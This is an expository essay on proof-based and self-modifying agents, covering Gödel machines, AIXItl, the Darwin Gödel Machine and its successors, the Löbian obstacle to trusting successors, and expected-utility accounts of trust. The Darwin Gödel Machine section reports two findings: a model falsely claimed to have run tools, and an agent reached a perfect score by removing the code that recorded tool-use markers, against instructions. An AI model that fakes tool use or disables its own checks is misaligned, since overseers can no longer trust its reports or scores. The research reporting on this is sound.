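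The post traces the failure to reasoning backward from an effect to its cause. The proof assumes that the agent takes action 1, which implies that its search succeeded, which in turn implies that PA is inconsistent. The logic is valid, but in causal models we work out what an action would lead to by setting the action by hand, cutting its links to its usual causes, and following only its consequences. Nobody has a fully satisfactory way to make the same cut between mathematical facts.

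*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* tried to save the idea by starting from stronger axioms. Let d(B) be the length of the shortest proof of B from the chosen axioms, and give B the score

d(not B) / (d(not B) + d(B)).

If the shortest proof of B has 100 symbols and the shortest proof of its negation has 9,900, B scores 0.99. For Eisenstat's problem, the axioms are those of PA, the consistency of PA, and A()=1. They contradict each other, so they prove everything. But the proof of U()=10 follows almost immediately from the code, while the shortest proof of U()=0 seems to require Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, so the score favors U()=10, which is the right answer.

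Eisenstat then found a counterexample to a version that assumes PA is sound, which is a stronger assumption than consistency. Let X be a mathematical statement with no short proof or disproof. Action a yields 10 if X is true and 0 if X is false, and action b yields 5. The agent takes a only if it finds a short proof that a yields 10, so it takes b. If we assume instead that it takes a, then it must have found such a proof, and since PA is sound, a yields 10. This argument is short whether or not X is true, so the score favors 10 even when X is false and a would have yielded 0.

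A commenter at first found nothing wrong with this answer, but then noticed that it again relies on reasoning backward from the action to the mathematics behind it. *Counterfactual Induction* later introduced a variant of logical induction that gives proof-length counterfactuals well-defined values even when the assumption is impossible.

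## Programs that change themselves after proving an improvement

The proof-based agents described so far choose actions but do not change their own code. A program can also treat a change to its code as an action, and make the change only after proving that it is an improvement. Schmidhuber (2003) gives a detailed design for such a program in *Gödel Machines*.

### The Gödel machine

A Gödel machine is a computer that receives inputs, some of them rewards, and produces outputs over a single lifetime. Its utility at any moment is usually the expected sum of its rewards over the rest of its life. One part of its initial program interacts with the environment and can be any existing learning algorithm, even a poor one. The other part, the proof searcher, looks for improvements to the whole program, including the searcher itself.

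The searcher uses a formal system with the standard axioms of arithmetic and probability, plus axioms that describe:

- the hardware, meaning how each instruction changes the machine's memory
- the rewards, and the costs of computing and acting
- the environment, for example a set of probability distributions that includes the true one
- the initial program, which the machine can quote by quining
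- the utility function

The search works as follows:

1. The searcher runs *proof techniques*, which are programs that write proofs. Each gets running time in proportion to its probability, and shorter programs have higher probabilities.
2. A proof technique can add an axiom to its proof, apply a rule of inference, or record part of the machine's current memory as an observed fact. No instruction can add an invalid step.
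3. The technique also writes a candidate program, the *switchprog*, which may rewrite any of the machine's software.
4. The machine checks whether the last line of the proof is a *target theorem*, which states that running the switchprog at a certain time t has higher utility than leaving the current program in place.
5. If so, and if t has not yet passed, the machine waits until t and runs the switchprog.

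A single bit in memory, the switchbit, records the decision. The target theorem has the form

u(state at t with the switchbit set to 1) > u(state at t with the switchbit set to 0).

If the bit is set to 0, the machine keeps its old program for now, but the searcher keeps running and may find something better. Suppose the machine has 100 days left and earns 1 a day. It finds a switchprog that would earn 2 a day but would delete the searcher, so switching is worth 200. If the searcher would otherwise find a program earning 3 a day after 10 days, continuing is worth 10 + 90 × 3 = 280, and the target theorem is false. If that discovery would take 60 days, continuing is worth 60 + 40 × 3 = 180, and the theorem is true.

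Schmidhuber points out that the machine does not always have to calculate expected utilities, because a proof only has to show which one is higher. For example, it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of one of the searcher's subroutines is worth the moment it takes to install the change, whatever the exact utilities are.

### What the optimality theorem guarantees

Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem states that if the formal system is consistent, then whenever the machine proves a target theorem, running the switchprog has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative. This is because the value of leaving the bit at 0 already takes into account every switchprog that the searcher would find later, so a switchprog that beats this value is better than waiting.

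The argument needs the axioms to be sound, not just consistent, and this includes the axioms about the hardware and environment as well as those of arithmetic. If the environment axioms are wrong, the machine may prove that a harmful rewrite is an improvement.

"Globally optimal" in the theorem is also limited to a comparison between the switchprog and what this particular searcher would go on to find, not every possible program. If the searcher is very slow, waiting gains little, so even a modest improvement can pass the test.

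The theorem also does not guarantee that the machine will ever change itself. A rewrite may be useful even when the axioms are too weak to prove that it is, and Schmidhuber notes that some environments and utility functions make every target theorem unprovable. In that case the machine keeps its initial program and wastes the time it spends searching.

Even when a proof exists, finding it may take too long. If a proof technique of probability P would find a proof in f steps, the searcher needs at most a constant multiple of f/P steps. A technique of 30 instructions, each chosen from 16 possibilities, has a probability of 16⁻³⁰, so 1/P is about 10³⁶. Computer scientists still call the search optimal up to a constant factor, because P does not depend on how hard the problem is. The machine may later replace the searcher with a faster one, but the slow searcher must first find the proof that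 justifies the replacement.

### Does the machine fall for spurious proofs?

The Gödel machine is a meliorizer whose fallback is to keep running its current program. Fallenstein's meliorizer gave up a $10 bill for a $5 bill after proving a misleading conditional about its fallback. The Gödel machine could make the same mistake if its target theorem consisted of two conditionals, "if the switchbit is 1, the utility is x" and "if the switchbit is 0, the utility is y". The second conditional would be true for every y as soon as the machine decided to switch.

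Schmidhuber's target theorem avoids these conditionals. It compares the utilities of two states, obtained by setting the switchbit to 1 or to 0 in the machine's state at time t. The hardware axioms specify what happens next from either state, even if the rest of the program already determines the bit's real value. A proof that the bit will be 1 therefore gives no information about the utility of the state in which it is 0. If the formal system is sound, a proved inequality correctly compares the utility of switching with the utility of the fallback.

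This remedy is the same as substituting the action into the agent's code, and it has the same weakness. Both sides of the inequality use the same environment state, so the comparison treats the contents of a box as fixed even if a predictor has already filled or emptied the box according to whether it expects the machine to switch.

Schmidhuber defines utility as an expectation conditional on the machine's state. If the axioms give the altered state a probability of 0, an ordinary conditional expectation is undefined, as it was for the robot that was certain to take its umbrella. The comparison works if we instead calculate the utility by running the hardware and environment forward from the altered state.

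### AIXItl: choosing the highest proved claim

Marcus Hutter's AIXItl also uses proofs to decide which program should be in control, but it compares many programs at once and can change its choice at every step. It is a computable substitute for AIXI, the ideal agent that weighs all computable environments. The t and l are limits on the running time and length of the programs it considers.

In each cycle, every candidate program suggests an action and claims a value for itself. Its true value is the expected future reward if that program controls the agent from then on, averaged over environments with AIXI's weights. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, calls a program a *valid approximation* if its claim never exceeds its true value, in any cycle and after any history. AIXItl works as follows:

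1. It generates every string of a fixed length L and keeps those that prove that some program is a valid approximation.
2. It discards programs longer than l.
3. In each cycle, it runs all the remaining programs for at most t steps. A program that does not finish in time gets a claim of 0.
4. It takes the action suggested by the program with the highest claim, observes the result, and starts the next cycle.

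Each claim is a guaranteed lower bound, so AIXItl follows the same rule as the proof-based agent that takes the action with the highest proved bound. Like that agent, it can miss a good option, because a better program may have a lower claim.

The best achievable value has computable lower bounds that converge to it, though no program can compute how close they are. For any number i, we can write a program that improves its lower bound for i steps, then outputs that bound as its claimed value, along with the corresponding action. We can easily prove that such a program never overstates its value. Spurious proofs are not a problem here, because each proof covers what a program would earn after every possible history, and none depends on which program AIXItl will choose.

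Hutter proves that in every cycle AIXItl's claim is at least as high as that of any program within the limits whose validity can be proved in length at most L. This guarantee about claims does not fully extend to rewards. Suppose program A correctly claims 10 in the first cycle, because its plan yields a reward of 10 at the end. In the second cycle A claims 0, which is still not an overstatement. Program B now correctly claims 1, so AIXItl abandons A's plan and may end up with a reward of 1.

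A stricter test would close this gap. With a fixed end date, we could require each program's claim to be no higher than the expected reward from the current cycle plus its own expected claim in the next. The highest claim in the first cycle would then be a lower bound on AIXItl's total expected reward, however often it switched programs.

The setup takes time proportional to L² × 2ᴸ, and each cycle takes time proportional to t × 2ˡ. For programs of up to 100 bits, the factor 2ˡ is about 10³⁰. The proofs have to be much longer than the programs they are about, and with a proof length limit of L = 1,000, the setup takes about 10³⁰⁷ steps. Hutter acknowledges that a program may act well without being able to justify a high claim, and that one program may be unable to continue a strategy that another began.

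A Gödel machine could start with AIXItl as the part that interacts with the environment. In Schmidhuber's example, the machine gets a reward each time it presses a lever. A short proof may then show that the machine should interrupt AIXItl's enormous setup and start pressing the lever. AIXItl can't make this change because its proof search is fixed.

### How far AIXI is from being computable

*On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that no program can compute AIXI's choices exactly. The proof uses an environment much like the evil problems for modal UDT. If a program could compute AIXI's choices, an environment could run that program and give the agent no reward as long as the agent made the same choices. Once the agent chose differently, the environment would give it the maximum reward forever.

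This environment would be computable, so AIXI gives it some positive weight w. While following its own policy, AIXI would learn to expect almost no reward, and eventually less than w. But deviating would have an expected value of at least w, so AIXI would deviate from its own policy, which is a contradiction.

*Limit computability* is a weaker property. It means some program produces a series of answers that eventually settles on the right one, although we may never know when it has. Hutter's 2003 paper described AIXI's choices as computable in this sense, but Leike and Hutter found two obstacles.

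AIXI may have to detect exact ties between actions. Also, the original definition with no fixed end date counts only rewards in futures that never end. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and then the world ends, while another gives a reward of 0.01 and the world continues without further rewards. That definition ranks the second action higher.

Accepting any action within ε of the best removes the first obstacle and counting all rewards removes the second, so AIXI with both changes is limit computable. The second change is needed because, under the original definition, Leike and Hutter construct a version of AIXI for which even choosing an action within some ε of the best is not limit computable. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) also gives a limit-computable agent that satisfies a weak form of optimality in the long run.

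Hutter expects AIXItl to approach AIXI as the limits on programs and proofs grow. But we can't tell from the process how much value AIXItl is still missing, so we don't know when to stop raising the limits.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine: tests instead of proofs

In practice, most changes to an AI system cannot be proved beneficial. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, give the example of adding a testing tool to a coding agent. A tool that seems useful may confuse the agent in a setting it wasn't designed for. Their system replaces the proof with a benchmark test.

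It starts with one coding agent, a program that uses a language model to edit software. The language model stays fixed, and only the code around it changes. In each round:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents.
2. A separate language model reads the log of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent edits a copy of its own code to make the improvement, producing a child.
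4. The system tests the child on coding tasks, and adds it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

A child does not have to outscore its parent to enter the archive. Scores matter when the system picks the next parent, with a probability proportional to

1/(1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n),

where a is the agent's score as a fraction and n is the number of its working children. An agent that scores 50% and has four working children gets a weight of 0.5/5 = 0.10. One that scores 30% and has none gets about 0.12, so the system is slightly more likely to pick the weaker agent.

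After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks in a subset of SWE-bench, a benchmark of problems from real software projects, compared with 20% for the original. Zhang and colleagues also tested versions without some of the system's features, on SWE-bench and on a subset of Polyglot, a benchmark of exercises in several programming languages:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
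| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always picks the best agent as the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Original agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The archive seems to matter most. In the lineage of the best agent on SWE-bench, two agents scored lower than their parents. A meliorizer that accepted only higher scores would have rejected both. A Gödel machine could accept such a change, because its utility includes the value of later rewrites, but it would first have to prove that later gains would outweigh the loss.

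The archive also lets the system recover from bad changes. Only 51.3% of the agents generated in the SWE-bench run could still edit code, so almost half of the changes broke something essential. The system discarded the broken children and kept their parents. A machine that overwrites its only copy cannot recover this way, which is one reason to require a proof before a Gödel machine changes itself.

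The scores overstate the improvement somewhat, because the system used the same tasks to guide its search and to measure progress. On Polyglot, the score rose by 24 points on the selected tasks but by only 16.5 points on the full benchmark, from 14.2% to 30.7%. The evidence that the changes help other language models is mixed. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent developed on SWE-bench raised the SWE-bench score from 19.0% to 59.5%, but the agent developed on Polyglot raised the Polyglot score only from 35.6% to 36.8%. One SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

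### A change that defeated the test

The language model sometimes wrote that it had run a tool when it had not. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues asked the system to fix this. Their code inserted markers whenever the agent really used a tool, and a hidden checker treated any marker in the model's own text as a sign of an invented tool call. The maximum score was 2.

One agent scored 1.67 through genuine improvements. Another scored 2.0 after only two changes by removing the code that recorded the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone. The checker then detected no problem, although the original one remained.

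Requiring a proof would not have prevented this, because the change did raise the score. If a Gödel machine had used that score as its utility function, it could have proved that removing the markers was an improvement. A proof protects against errors about which program scores higher, but it doesn't ensure that the score measures what the designers want.

### Later systems based on tests

A low-scoring agent can have excellent descendants, so its own score may be a poor guide to whether it is worth modifying. The Huxley-Gödel Machine (2025) instead estimates how productive an agent's whole line of descendants will be. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes this measure as a way to approximate the Gödel machine.

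According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the system's designers prove that, under certain assumptions, knowing the measure's true value would be enough to simulate a Gödel machine. But that value depends on descendants that do not exist yet, so the system has to estimate it. One of its agents, running on GPT-5, solved 57% of the tasks in a smaller version of SWE-bench, matching the best human-designed agents.

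The Darwin Gödel Machine also has a fixed procedure for proposing changes, which its designers wrote for coding. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, made this procedure part of the code that the agent can edit. They tested the new system on predicting whether conferences would accept research papers, and on designing rewards for training a simulated robot:

| System | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
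|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The new system clearly beat the original Darwin Gödel Machine, but its lead over the version adapted by hand was not statistically significant. The initial agent's score of zero on paper decisions is also misleading, because that agent gave its answers in the wrong format. Part of the improvement came from learning the right format.

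There is better evidence that the system improved its way of improving. Zhang and colleagues used procedures that had evolved on the paper and robot tasks to develop agents that grade mathematics solutions. These procedures produced large gains within 50 rounds, while the initial procedure produced little or none. The language models and evaluation methods stayed fixed, and Zhang and colleagues state that the results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

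### What stronger theorem provers would add

By late 2026, AI systems could prove research-level theorems and write proofs that a computer can check. This makes the Gödel machine's search more practical, since a good prover does not have to try proof techniques almost blindly. The most promising rewrites concern only the code. For example, a machine might prove that a new subroutine always returns the same output as the old one in half as many steps.

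The value of most changes to a coding agent depends on how a language model will respond to tasks that people have not yet set. The model is a program, so axioms can describe it exactly, although proving anything useful about its billions of parameters would be hard. But those axioms can't establish which tasks will arrive, so the machine also needs axioms about its environment, which someone has to supply or infer from data.

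A proof can use test results. Suppose an agent solves 100 of 200 tasks that played no part in its development, and we take as an axiom that these tasks and all future ones are independent random draws from the same source. Hoeffding's inequality then gives a lower bound of about 41% on the agent's true success rate, by a method that overstates the rate at most 5% of the time. The proof is easy, but the axiom is doubtful because it fails if users start bringing different kinds of tasks.

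If the axioms are wrong, a stronger prover may do harm, because it will find more of their false consequences, including that some rewrites are improvements when they are not. Even if the axioms about the environment are true, a rewrite that replaces the proof searcher itself is hard to justify, because the machine must then rely on proofs it has not yet seen.

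## The Löbian obstacle to trusting a successor

An agent that hands control to a more capable successor is in the same position as a Gödel machine that replaces its own proof searcher. The agent can't foresee each action of a successor that is better at choosing actions, so it has to approve the successor on general grounds, such as the successor's decision rule. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, who set out the problem in 2013, call this the *Vingean principle*, after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge.

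Their paper studies *tiling agents*, which approve the construction of highly similar agents with similar goals, according to the abstract in Yudkowsky's announcement, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* (2013). The design then repeats from one generation to the next, like tiles across a floor. The most straightforward design does not tile, because of Löb's theorem.

### How the obstacle arises

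Suppose a program controls the gates of a dam, and its goal G is that the reservoir never overflows. The world is deterministic, and the program reasons about it in a formal system T that includes PA. Like Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's agent, it takes an action a only if it finds a proof that the action achieves the goal:

T ⊢ a → G.

If T is sound, every action the program takes achieves G. Now suppose the program could build a faster successor, S, that uses the same system and the same rule. We would have the same reason to trust S as to trust the original. But before the program can build S, it must prove that building S achieves G. Assume it can show that S will find some action its rule allows. The natural proof then goes as follows:

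1. S's code shows that S takes an action a only after finding a proof of a → G. So T ⊢ a → □(a → G).
2. Whatever T proves about G is true, so □(a → G) → (a → G).
3. Therefore G holds, whichever action S takes.

T cannot supply step 2 in general. By Löb's theorem, T proves □(a → G) → (a → G) only if it already proves a → G. The program could look for a separate proof of a → G for every action S might take, but it would then be working out S's decisions in advance, which it can't do under the Vingean principle.

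A system that proved step 2 for every action would be worse. By Löb's theorem, it would prove a → G for every a, including keeping the gates shut during a flood. S's rule would then allow every action, and S might take the first one it considered. If S kept the gates shut and the reservoir overflowed, T would have proved something false. And if T proved that *all* its theorems are true, including 0 = 1 if that were a theorem, T would be inconsistent.

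The obstacle doesn't arise if the original program stays in place and checks each of S's proofs before S acts. Once the program has checked a proof of a → G, it doesn't need a general guarantee about T. But then S can act no faster than the original program can check its proofs, and nothing can replace the original program.

### Successors with weaker systems

Löb's theorem limits what a system can prove about its own proofs, but a stronger system can still prove a weaker one consistent. PA+1 is PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent, PA+2 adds the consistency of PA+1, and so on. If the original program uses PA+3, it can approve a successor that uses PA+2.

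To see why, suppose PA+2 proved a → G, the successor took action a, and the reservoir overflowed anyway on some day. PA+2 could prove everything that happened up to that day, including that the successor took a and that G is false. PA+2 would then be inconsistent, but PA+3 has an axiom saying that PA+2 is consistent. So PA+3 proves that whatever PA+2 proves about G is true.

This argument works because an overflow would be detectable after a finite time. If the goal were to drain the reservoir eventually, no finite history could establish failure. The program would then need an axiom that the successor's system is sound for statements of this kind, which is a stronger assumption than consistency.

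The chain avoids contradiction, but it ends. The agent using PA+3 builds one using PA+2, which builds one using PA+1, which builds one using PA, and the last agent can't approve a successor of this kind. Starting with PA+1,000,000 only postpones the end. A system containing the axioms of every PA+n would let the first agent choose any n for its successor, so the number of generations wouldn't have to be fixed at the outset, but after that choice at most n more generations could follow the successor. Logicians can extend the hierarchy with ordinals, which continue counting past the infinite, but every descending sequence of ordinals is finite.

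Each successor also has a weaker system than its parent, no matter how much faster it is. In Troll Bridge, an agent using PA+1 crosses, but if it handed the decision to a successor using PA, the successor would not cross.

### An infinite descent

The chain need never end, because there is an infinite sequence of systems T₀, T₁, T₂, … in which each proves the next one consistent. Tₙ is PA with the added axiom that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, unless some number up to n encodes a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, in which case Tₙ is just PA. The diagonal lemma justifies this apparently circular definition.

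If ZFC is consistent, as nearly all mathematicians believe, the exception never applies, and each system proves the next one consistent. It is less obvious that the systems really are consistent. The proof imagines that ZFC is not:

1. ZFC does not prove its own consistency. So if we add to ZFC the axiom that ZFC is inconsistent, the result, Z, is consistent, even though the axiom is false.
2. Z proves that some smallest number N encodes a contradiction in ZFC. By the definition, T_N is then PA, which Z proves is sound. So the axiom that T_N is consistent is true, which makes the system before it sound too, and so on back to T₀. Z therefore proves that every Tₙ is consistent.
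3. If some Tₙ were in fact inconsistent, Z could verify the contradiction, and Z would be inconsistent too. Since Z is consistent, so is every Tₙ.

An agent using T₀ can thus approve a successor using T₁, which can approve one using T₂, and so on forever. However, the systems stay consistent only as long as none of them can prove that ZFC is consistent. If we added the consistency of ZFC as an axiom to every system, the exception would disappear, but every system would then be inconsistent, by an argument like the one for Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

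The systems also get strictly weaker along the sequence, and each proves only that the next is consistent. A proof of consistency is enough for the dam but not for every goal. No program can generate an infinite sequence of sound systems in which each proves that the next is fully sound.

### Parametric polymorphism

Another remedy in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper lets every generation use the same system. They call it *parametric polymorphism*, after a programming technique in which one piece of code works for every type of data. Add to PA a symbol κ, which stands for some unspecified natural number. Then add this axiom for every formula φ:

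if κ > 0 and □φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1).

The box refers to proofs in the new system itself. The system therefore trusts its own proofs, but only after lowering κ by one.

This axiom does not lead to contradiction. If κ is 0, the axiom has no effect, so everything the system proves is true when κ is 0. If everything the system proves is true when κ is some number k, then the axiom holds when κ is k + 1, so everything the system proves is true then too. By induction, the system is sound whatever number κ stands for.

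At the dam, each agent may now take an action if it proves that the reservoir will not overflow today or in the κ days after today. Suppose today's agent considers handing over to a successor that starts work tomorrow with the same system and the same rule:

1. The agent proves directly that the reservoir will not overflow today.
2. The successor will act only on a proof that there will be no overflow tomorrow or in the κ days after tomorrow.
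3. If κ > 0, the new axiom implies that there really will be no overflow tomorrow or in the κ − 1 days after tomorrow. That covers the κ days after today.
4. If κ = 0, only today matters, and step 1 covers it.

So the agent approves the handover, and the successor can approve its own successor by the same argument. Since the system's theorems are true for every value of κ, we can conclude that the reservoir never overflows.

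An agent of this kind never discovers anything about κ, which is how the discussion of *tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism* answers the worry that κ must run out after some number of generations. By the soundness argument, the system's theorems are all true when κ is 0, so it cannot prove that κ is greater than 0 or that κ has any particular value. Each agent starts with the same unspecified number as the one before it.

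The drawback is that the agent proves only that the reservoir is safe for κ days. Its real goal is for the reservoir to be safe forever, and we have to reason outside the system to conclude that it is. Goals without a deadline cause more trouble. Suppose the goal is for somebody to press a button, today or on any later day. A successor's proof that the button will get pressed helps today's agent only if κ > 0, which today's agent cannot prove.

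This restriction prevents a mistake known as the *procrastination paradox*. An agent that fully trusted its successor could reason that tomorrow's agent will act only on a proof that the button gets pressed, so the button will get pressed and there is no need to press it today. Every later agent could reason the same way, and none of them would ever press the button.

### Logics that block Löb's theorem

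We could also change the logic so that the proof of Löb's theorem fails. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) does this for logics of knowledge and belief. The proof uses the principle D3, that if A is provable, then it is provable that A is provable. For beliefs, this becomes *positive introspection*, the principle that if an agent believes A, then it believes that it believes A.

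Ahrenbach shows that several standard logics with positive introspection become contradictory once the agent can form sentences about its own beliefs. One popular logic, KD45, has a theorem that the agent does not believe a contradiction. The agent believes every theorem, including this one, so it believes a contradiction, by the same step that leads from Löb's theorem to Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

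Ahrenbach proposes two *Löb-safe* logics that leave out positive introspection, so the agent may believe something without believing that it believes it. In both, whatever the agent knows is true, whatever it knows it also believes, and it believes no contradictions. The first adds a weak substitute for introspection, that if the agent believes A, its beliefs do not rule out that it knows A. The second requires only that its knowledge not rule this out. Requiring the agent to believe that it knows A whenever it believes A would bring positive introspection back, because knowledge implies belief.

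These logics avoid Löb's theorem but not every problem of self-reference. Let λ be a sentence equivalent to "the agent does not know λ".

1. Suppose the agent knows λ. Whatever it knows is true, so λ is true, and the agent does not know λ. This is a contradiction, so the agent does not know λ.
2. But λ is equivalent to the conclusion of step 1, so λ is a theorem.
3. In both logics the agent knows every theorem, so it knows λ, which contradicts step 1.

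This argument does not use positive introspection. Richard Montague published a general result of this kind in 1963. Ahrenbach wants agents to be able to reason about such sentences, so the rules for knowledge need a further restriction. The argument does not apply to the rules for belief, because beliefs can be false.

The dam program also cannot drop D3, because PA proves it. The Löb-safe logics are therefore better suited to agents whose beliefs do not come from formal proofs.

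A more radical change is to tolerate contradictions. The comments on *Tiling Agents* discuss agents based on *paraconsistent* logic, in which a contradiction does not imply every statement. In one such logic, LP, a sentence can be both true and false. Suppose A is both, and B is only false. The conditional "if A then B" counts as true, because A is false. Since A is also true, modus ponens would let us derive B, which is not true. So modus ponens, which the proof of Löb's theorem uses many times, is not generally valid in LP.

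According to the proposal's author, a version of arithmetic based on this logic can prove that its own theorems are true without proving everything. The author was not certain which step of Löb's proof fails. However, the agent may prove both that an action achieves its goal and that the action does not. The author agreed with a commenter that the agent needs a rule against taking such actions, but the commenter doubted that the rule would be easy to write. Another commenter cited the procrastination paradox and asked whether a proof in this system that an action achieves the goal gives any guarantee that it will. The author did not answer that question, which matters most for a proof-based agent.

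### Trust as a comparison of expected utilities

All these remedies require the agent to prove that its successor will succeed. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) drop this requirement in *Understanding Trust* and define trust as a comparison, in which one decision-maker trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other, given the chance. They credit Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, though Armstrong did not show that any particular agent would trust its successor.

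In the model, an agent has a policy, which assigns an action to every observation it might make. A self-modifying action changes the policy by forcing certain actions in response to other observations. Each self-modifying action has a harmless lookalike. For example, a robot can solder its own circuits or pretend to, and nobody watching can tell the difference.

The agents follow updateless decision theory, because an agent that changes its mind as it learns may want to restrict its later choices. In counterfactual mugging, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a commitment to pay is worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 10 = $45. An agent that will refuse once it sees heads therefore has a reason to rewrite itself before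 the toss. An updateless agent judges every action by its initial probabilities, so it pays without rewriting itself.

UDT 1.1 chooses a whole policy in one calculation, while UDT 1.0 makes a separate calculation for each observation.

The first theorem, about UDT 1.1, assumes *Policy Fairness*, meaning that two policies with the same outward behavior have the same expected utility. Any policy with self-modifications then has an equally good counterpart without them, so UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because a single calculation settles every action, leaving no later decision for the agent to trust, and because a powerful agent could not realistically plan everything at once.

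UDT 1.0 does make later decisions, but it can fail to coordinate them. Suppose it must press a red or green button twice, and remembers the rules but not its first choice. It gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks its other press has a 20% chance of being green, then green is worth 0.2 × $10 = $2 and red is worth 0.8 × $5 = $4, so it presses red. If it could make both presses green, it would get $10, so it would prefer to modify itself.

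The second theorem rules out such cases by adding an assumption called *Policy Coordination*. It requires that if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's actual policy, each of that policy's actions, judged separately, must look at least as good as the agent's actual action. Under both assumptions, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modifying action. But the agent trusts itself only because of what Demski and colleagues call a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that its own decisions are good.

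The third theorem makes the agent reason about how it will decide. It has five assumptions, which I will state for an action now and an action later:

- *Limited Self-Modification*: a self-modifying action changes exactly one other action, and cannot force a further self-modification.
- *Fine-Grained Fairness*: a self-modifying action is worth the same as its lookalike combined with the later action it would have forced.
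- *Faith in Joint Argmax*: the agent expects at least the value of the best pair of actions if its later action is "whichever one belongs to the best pair", even though it may not know which action that is.
- *Action Coordination*: the agent is certain that the later action that is best on its own also belongs to the best pair.
- *Knowledge of Decision Procedure*: the agent is certain that it will take whichever action UDT 1.0 selects.

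Suppose a self-modifying action would force some later action X. By Fine-Grained Fairness, the self-modifying action is worth the same as its lookalike followed by X, which is worth at most as much as the best pair. By Faith in Joint Argmax, the agent expects at least as much if it acts now without modifying itself and later takes whichever action belongs to the best pair. By Action Coordination, that is the later action that is best on its own. By Knowledge of Decision Procedure, the agent will take this action anyway, so it gains nothing by modifying itself.

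The agent does not have to know which action it will take later, so the theorem is consistent with the Vingean principle. However, Demski and colleagues call Faith in Joint Argmax almost a violation of the principle, and compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. Suppose the agent values the best pair of actions at 10, but expects only 9 from leaving the later choice to its own calculation, because it might make a mistake. It would then rather force the later action now.

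Demski and colleagues also give an earlier variant as a fourth theorem, though they prefer the third. The fourth replaces Faith in Joint Argmax with *Faith in Argmax*, which concerns one choice at a time. It also replaces Action Coordination with *Naive Action Coordination*, which requires the agent to be certain that learning one of its actions would not change which other action is best. The button game always violates Naive Action Coordination, because the best response to green is green and the best response to red is red. The game can satisfy Action Coordination, because green is best on its own if the agent thinks its other press has more than a one-third chance of being green.

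They describe all four results as mathematical sketches and call the limits on self-modification severe. The third theorem also requires an agent that can assign expectations to its own expectations, and the known framework for doing this without contradiction is not computationally feasible. Even the updateless starting point is doubtful for an agent with limited computing power, because the agent's earliest beliefs can be almost arbitrary, which gives it little reason to keep acting on them.

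### Letting the agent learn to trust itself

A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, weakens the most doubtful assumption. It first shows that if the agent underestimates the result of its own later calculation by at most ε, it prefers a self-modifying action by at most ε, so errors do not grow in the proof. In the example with values of 10 and 9, ε is 1.

In the follow-up, the agent then makes the same decisions repeatedly and learns what its actions are worth. Under further assumptions, its average preference for modifying itself shrinks to zero. One version assumes that the agent's current and later actions are statistically independent, and that one current action is best whatever the later action is, which excludes the button game. Another version drops both assumptions but requires the agent to keep trying every pair of current and later actions,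 in an ever smaller fraction of rounds. The agent does not have to try self-modification, because it can test the lookalike together with the later action.

An average preference for self-modification that shrinks to zero is a weak guarantee when changes are irreversible. The average would still shrink to zero if the agent strongly preferred to modify itself in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, because only 100 of the first 10,000 rounds are square numbers. A bad modification in any of those rounds could be permanent. Trying every pair of actions is also unacceptable if one action floods the valley below the dam.

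The follow-up still allows a self-modification to change only one action, and it assumes that the successor keeps the same learning process. It leaves open the case of a successor with its own learning process, which would have different estimates. Demski's *Communication & Trust Writing Notes* (2025) record another attempt to improve the theorems, by allowing instances of a UDT agent to communicate.

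### Does the obstacle matter in practice?

In the 2013 announcement, Yudkowsky argues for proof because risks add up over many self-modifications. If an agent makes 1,000 changes to itself, and each has an independent 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 63%. Tests of average performance cannot easily make the risk per change low enough. Proofs do not fail independently, because if the axioms are true, every proven claim is true, however many there are.

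The argument is strongest for changes to code, because a computer chip is a nearly deterministic environment that axioms can describe well. It is weaker for claims about the outside world, where the axioms are doubtful and one false axiom can undermine every proof. It also doesn't show that the agent must approve successors that use its own proof system, because a fixed checker could examine each change.

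Commenters on the announcement disputed its relevance. One imagined an AI that changes only its beliefs, never its thinking algorithm or goal. Another argued that there might be 10¹⁰ equally plausible models of a self-improving AI, so work on any one of them was unlikely to be useful. This commenter suggested that such an AI might resemble a chess program that tunes its own evaluation of positions, or even the Chinese economy, and thought researchers could wait until they knew what advanced AI would look like.

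Yudkowsky accepted that the paper's agents are very far from how a realistic AI would work. But someone who could not say how to play perfect chess with unlimited computing power would have no hope of building a practical chess program, and Yudkowsky thought self-modification might be similar. A precise model also lets researchers say exactly what it leaves out. The announcement describes two problems as deeper than the Löbian obstacle: extending the design to probabilistic agents and to agents with limited computing power.

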